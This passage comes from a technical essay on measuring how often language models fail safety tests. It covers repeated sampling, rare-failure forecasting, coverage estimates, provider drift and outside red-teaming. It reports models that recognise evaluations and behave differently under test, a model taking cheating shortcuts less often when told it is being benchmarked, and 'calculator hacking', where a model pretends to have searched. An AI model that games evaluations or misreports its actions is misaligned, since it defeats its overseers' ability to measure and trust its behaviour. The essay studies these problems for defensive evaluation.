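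The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated runs. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then a prompt that never produces a harmful reply still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 runs. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a rule based on refusal phrases gave a 100% success rate after 100 repetitions. Every request had received at least one reply without a listed phrase, but some of those replies were incoherent.

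SEFZ handles varying outputs by merging the records of its three runs, so a forbidden chain in any of them counts as a violation. Li and colleagues call the merged record a "conservative over-approximation" of what the agent can do, since it may combine events from separate runs. Three runs catch common violations, but they have about an 86% chance of missing a violation that occurs in 5% of runs.

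Moshood and colleagues took every prompt that LEST had flagged and ran it four more times. Their classifiers labelled 79.4% of GPT-5.5's new replies and 80.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's as compliance. One confirmed failure, Claude's list of offensive terms, recurred in all four reruns. However, people had rejected most of the original flags, so the percentages mainly measure how stable the classifiers' labels were. Estimating a success rate still requires fresh runs, because a fuzzer selects prompts that have just succeeded, and some of them succeeded by chance.

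### Forecasting rare failures

A developer can't run every prompt a million times, but may be able to estimate rare failures from a smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. If a model answers *n* different queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is

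1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of query *i* and ∏ means the product over all *n* queries. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to contain worse ones. The researchers therefore forecast how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one query in *n* reaches. If the scores follow a common pattern for extreme values, then for large *n*

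log(1/*n*) = *a* *Q*(*n*) + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the top score by the same amount. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger values of *n*.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote queries asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

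The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all now old. Most of them measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which the researchers could calculate without generating replies. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled replies repeatedly and counted those that contained a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

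The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas providers handle billions of queries a day.

For some forecasts, Jones and colleagues count a query as a failure only if its elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, which they vary from 0.1 to 0.9. This separates prompts that routinely produce harm from flukes, and it gives a fuzzer a stable target. But small probabilities add up, and the researchers found that the overall risk could be high even when no single query had a high probability.

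Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a test can miss when it samples only one reply. They sent 313 harmful queries, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. The table compares one reply at temperature 0 with 10,000 replies at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Queries with a harmful reply: one run | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 runs |
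|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge model labelled the replies, so false flags may account for part of the increase. The differences between models are still informative, since Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B look similar after one run but not after 10,000. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) likewise found that models with similar scores in a shallow test could have very different failure rates, and that deeper sampling changed their ranking.

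To avoid 10,000 runs per query, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, sample *k* replies from it, and correct for the alteration. The estimate is

(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) *M*(*x*)/*U*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if reply *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise, *M*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives that reply, and *U*(*x*) is the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to give a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

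This method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester can't use it on a hosted model. A rate for one prompt also doesn't carry over to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

### Choosing an acceptable rate

Language models can still be tested usefully even though their failures can't be replayed like a contract's. Testing them takes more runs, and the result is an estimate with a margin of error instead of a yes or no. Engineers routinely test parts that fail only occasionally, and medical researchers test drugs that help only some patients. Huo and colleagues point to existing methods for testing programs with random behaviour.

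The larger problem is that somebody has to choose a threshold. A contract tester can demand that a known attack never work, but a provider that samples its model's replies rarely can, so it must decide how often each kind of failure may happen. According to Huo and colleagues, agent developers already use acceptable failure thresholds, but these are judgments made for each project, and no formal standard exists.

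The right threshold depends on the harm, the number of users and how often someone can try again. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. It would produce one such reply a day on average. That may be tolerable for a rude answer but not for usable instructions for a weapon. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time will probably fail on a single try, but an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. A provider can reduce this risk by suspending accounts that keep trying.

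Verifying a strict threshold takes many runs. A tester needs about three million independent runs without a failure to show by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below one in a million. Forecasting and importance sampling reduce the number of runs, but the result depends on their assumptions.

Developers would still need a threshold with deterministic software, because a small change in wording could turn a refusal into compliance. They would have to measure how many prompts fail instead of how often one prompt fails. Debugging would be much easier, though, because they could replay a failure exactly.

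For some agents, a fixed check outside the model, such as the confirmation gate Yin tested, can remove much of the uncertainty. Such a gate is ordinary software, so a tester can replay an attack on it just as they would on a smart contract. The model's varying behaviour then matters less for the actions the gate covers, but it still matters just as much for the text the model writes.

Data from real deployments could show whether estimated failure rates are reliable enough to act on. Jones and colleagues only simulated deployments, so their results don't settle this. To test it, a developer would choose a threshold for each kind of failure before testing, forecast the failure rate from tests under the same settings that users get, and have people confirm failures in samples of real traffic. If forecasts for several successive models came within a factor of ten of the confirmed rates, even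 as attackers adapted, a developer could reasonably use them to decide on a release, with a safety margin of at least tenfold. If the forecasts were often much too low, repeated runs would still help compare two versions of a model, but they couldn't show that either version met the threshold.

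## What does a test run without findings show?

A fuzzing run that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety even for a smart contract. ContractFuzzer missed 115 of the 121 reentrancy flaws in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. For a language model, a run without findings is even weaker evidence, because an outsider can't see how much of the model's behaviour the tests reached or estimate how many kinds of failure they missed. The provider may also change the service after the test, and the model may behave differently during the test because it recognises that it is being tested.

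### How much the tests reached

A contract tester can find out which code the run executed. The instrumented machine logs instructions, so the tester can list the branches (the alternative paths at each decision in the code) that no test has taken. If the withdrawal function never ran, the lack of findings in it is no evidence that it is safe. High coverage doesn't prove that a contract is safe either, because a flaw may need a particular amount or order of calls. Wu and colleagues also criticize researchers for measuring coverage inconsistently, some by instructions and others by branches. Low coverage is still a clear warning that the tests missed code, and an outside tester who sees only a model's text gets no such warning.

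Even a developer with full access to a model has no good equivalent of code coverage. The software that runs a neural network performs much the same operations on every input, and the differences in behaviour come from the weights. A handful of prompts can therefore execute nearly all the code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. They hoped inactive neurons would indicate untested behaviour, as unexecuted branches do in ordinary programs.

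Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* Tests they generated to increase neuron coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and favored certain predictions. That counts against neuron coverage as a target, but neuron activity can still be useful for guiding a search. NeuronFuzz uses it to look for jailbreaks, not to measure how complete the search was.

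Recent work on testing AI agents has mostly moved away from measuring coverage of code or neurons. VeriGrey, the fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues, tracks sequences of tool calls instead. Huo and colleagues report that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for when a set of tests is sufficient. Developers make do with known edge cases, samples of past trajectories and groups of similar queries. Huo and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of tool use, memory states and effects on the environment, but consider the exact definitions an open problem.

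### Estimating what remains unseen

A tester who can't list everything a program might do may be able to estimate how much the tests have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology to do this. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest will miss some rare species, but the number of species found only once indicates how many are missing. In fuzzing, each test corresponds to a sampled insect and each kind of program behaviour to a species.

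Suppose that a fuzzer has run *n* tests and that *f*₁ kinds of behaviour appeared exactly once. The chance that the next test shows a new kind is then roughly

*f*₁ / *n*.

If 20 behaviours appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour is about 0.2%, or one in 500. If the 10,000 tests were shuffled, the last one would show something new only if its behaviour appeared nowhere else in the run, which is true of 20 of the tests. The chance for the next test is almost the same.

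This estimate is also an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes a vulnerability, provided the tester's tools would record the vulnerability as a new kind of behaviour. The real chance is usually lower because most new behaviours are harmless.

Böhme demonstrated the method by running the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a software library that reads images. Each "species" was a path through the code, combined with whether the program crashed.

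| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths already found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last row depends on an estimate of the total number of paths, approximately

*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

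where *S* is the number of paths found so far and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. The 24-hour figures imply a total of about 5,200 paths. After a week AFL had found 5,392, so the earlier estimate was slightly too low. The program never crashed.

These figures apply only to inputs that AFL could generate from its starting files and mutations. The same limit applies to contract fuzzing. EOSFuzzer was unlikely to generate the ten payments that expose the flaw in lottery10, but an attacker can make them deliberately.

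The method also assumes a fixed way of drawing tests, but AFL uses earlier results to choose later inputs. Böhme found that the estimates still improved as the run grew longer, but AFL could make sudden advances that the method did not predict. Ten minutes into the run, the method predicted that AFL's coverage would reach 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%.

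*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the framework as independent of any programming language or testing technique, so it could in principle apply to language models. But it is hard to decide what counts as a kind of behaviour. Suppose a model gives 10,000 differently worded refusals. If each wording is its own kind, *f*₁/*n* is 100%. If the only kinds are "refusal" and "compliance", it is zero, even though the next prompt might get the model to comply. Both figures follow from the choice of categories, so neither is much evidence about the model. Agents are easier to handle because a tester can count distinct sequences of tool calls, but the same sequence can be harmless in one case and harmful in another.

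A tester could keep the sampling method constant by drawing prompts at random from a fixed collection. The estimate would then hold for that collection, but not necessarily for an attacker who revises each prompt after reading the last reply, because that attacker draws from a different set of prompts. An adaptive fuzzer imitates such an attacker better but makes the estimate less reliable.

### A service that changes

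A contract tester can copy the target, reset it after each test and return to the same code a year later. If the live contract sits behind a proxy, its developers can replace the code, but the replacement appears on the public blockchain. The provider of a language model, however, can change the weights, the filters or the rules for an account without changing the model's name.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two studies that found such changes from outside. In one, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The other found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also measured how often a single version gave a different answer to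 a repeated question, which was 2.8% for one model and 7.0% for the other. Without such a baseline, a tester could mistake random variation for an update.

Kaplan's method compares two samples from the same model to measure the noise, then calculates how large a change could have gone undetected. It reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points, which is useful for common behaviours but too coarse for rare ones. A failure rate could rise from 0.1% to 1% undetected.

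A model's settings can matter as much as updates to it. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. A test run that found nothing with reasoning on would therefore have misled testers about a service that turned reasoning off to save money.

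Filters can also change which model the tester is examining. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for biology, cybersecurity and the development of frontier AI models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, Anthropic first planned to alter some queries and steer the model's answers without telling the user. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after heavy criticism, and now visibly sends flagged queries to an older model, Opus 4.8. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated two days after the first version, mentions an "initial version" of the safeguards for frontier model development.

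Anthropic had disclosed its plan, but under the original version a tester could not have identified which replies came from an altered query. Even under the current plan, a tester who counts every refusal as Fable 5's may partly be measuring Opus 4.8.

### The rules on outside testing

Anyone can copy a public contract and attack the copy without permission. Testing a hosted model means attacking the provider's live service, and providers' terms of use generally forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. To the provider, a fuzzer that sends thousands of jailbreak attempts looks much like an attacker. If the provider suspends the account mid-run, the test may end with few findings for reasons unrelated to the model's safety.

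In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers for a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith, and a technical one, protecting those researchers' accounts from suspension. They argued that without these protections, some researchers avoid the work or keep their findings to themselves. Published results then make models look safer than the unpublished ones would.

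*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes, and a way to pass reports to every affected developer, since one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outside researchers for universal jailbreaks through bug bounties, but a bounty limited to selected participants or one kind of flaw doesn't give general permission to test.

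Permission also wouldn't give outsiders the most useful data. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see how its models behave in real conversations, because those conversations are private.

### Models that recognise tests

A contract can behave differently in a test than in use, as BDSM_Crowdsale did because the test took place after its deadline. The cause is a condition in the code, which a tester can read and reproduce. A language model, however, can pick up on many small cues that a conversation is artificial, and nobody has a complete list of them.

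*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish evaluations from real use. Each model classified records of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies that keep their weights private scored highest in its family.

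Direct questions measure what a model can recognise when prompted, which may be more than it notices unprompted. The score also depends on the real conversations chosen for comparison. Li and colleagues found that every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

Conventional safety tests can be even easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own records. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each set of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning often cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Some of the real conversations it misclassified were school assignments or came from users informally testing the model.

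Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' ability to recognize tests rose within a few months from almost none to nearly the level of US models.

Some testers have responded by withholding conclusions. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because the model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that, for the same reason, declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment.

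A model's recognising a test affects what a run without findings shows only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports one of the largest measured effects, from a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

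Researchers with access to a model's internals can test the effect more directly. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card reporting that suppressing one internal signal of test recognition moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing others had much smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another experiment, in which adding or removing open reasoning models' statements about being tested had little or no effect on their answers. Such statements may therefore be a poor guide to whether recognition affects behaviour.

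The effect can also go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. The models may have done badly in the tests partly because they guessed the wrong purpose.

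Developers' reports don't yet settle how much recognizing a test changes the newest models' behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's tools linked internal signs of test recognition to a specific choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that the card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

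The size of the effect matters when a tester uses a run without findings to set an upper bound on the failure rate. A thousand runs without a failure give a bound of about 0.3%, but only under test conditions. If the model failed five times as often in real use, roughly the ratio in peralice's experiment, the bound there would be about 1.5%. Repeating the same test more times would not reveal the difference.

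### Narrow claims and how to check them

A run without findings can still support a narrow claim. A tester can report that a certain number of attempts from listed classes of attack all failed against one version of a service, on given dates and with given settings. Similarly, when its tests fail to contradict a developer's claim, LEST labels the result "no counterexample observed". A narrow claim like this is useful to a developer who wants to know whether an old jailbreak has returned, and testers can make it without knowing every other way the model could fail.

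Narrow tests can also lead to real improvements. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and created new tests from the observed failures. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in deployment. Because the tests were based on real events, they were less likely to measure something that only happened in a laboratory.

A run without findings is more convincing if the same fuzzer has found comparable flaws elsewhere. Contract testers can check this on contracts with labelled flaws. For language models, a tester could train a known weakness into an open model and check whether the fuzzer finds it. If the fuzzer misses it, a run without findings on other models means little. Finding it would be less conclusive, since a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one.

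A stronger check is to compare forecasts with real use, as Williams and colleagues have done for ordinary conversations. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used its rate of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with the rate after release. This method kept the test realistic, as GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of the simulated conversations as evaluations.

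Across 60 comparisons of three models, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although they were usually better when a rate changed substantially.

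The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and their audit after release found none. This is some of the most direct support for such a narrow claim. However, they used the same kind of automated audit before and after release, so both audits could miss the same failures. The main evidence that this kind of audit can find new failures is that it would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 when applied retrospectively.

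The method also does little to detect rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. A forecast can go out of date quickly. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI updated its instructions to the model. Outsiders can use public conversations instead of private ones, but the average forecast was then off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own data.

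These results concern ordinary users, but attackers look for the prompts that a sample of ordinary traffic leaves out. To learn what a run without findings shows about attacks, a developer could record before release which classes of attack the fuzzer tried and how often each succeeded, then count confirmed successful attacks of each class in real use, adjusting for how often people attempted them. If the classes without findings produced far fewer successful attacks over several releases, a run without findings would be good evidence about those classes. If they produced about as many as the other classes, such a run would show only that the fuzzer had failed to find an attack.
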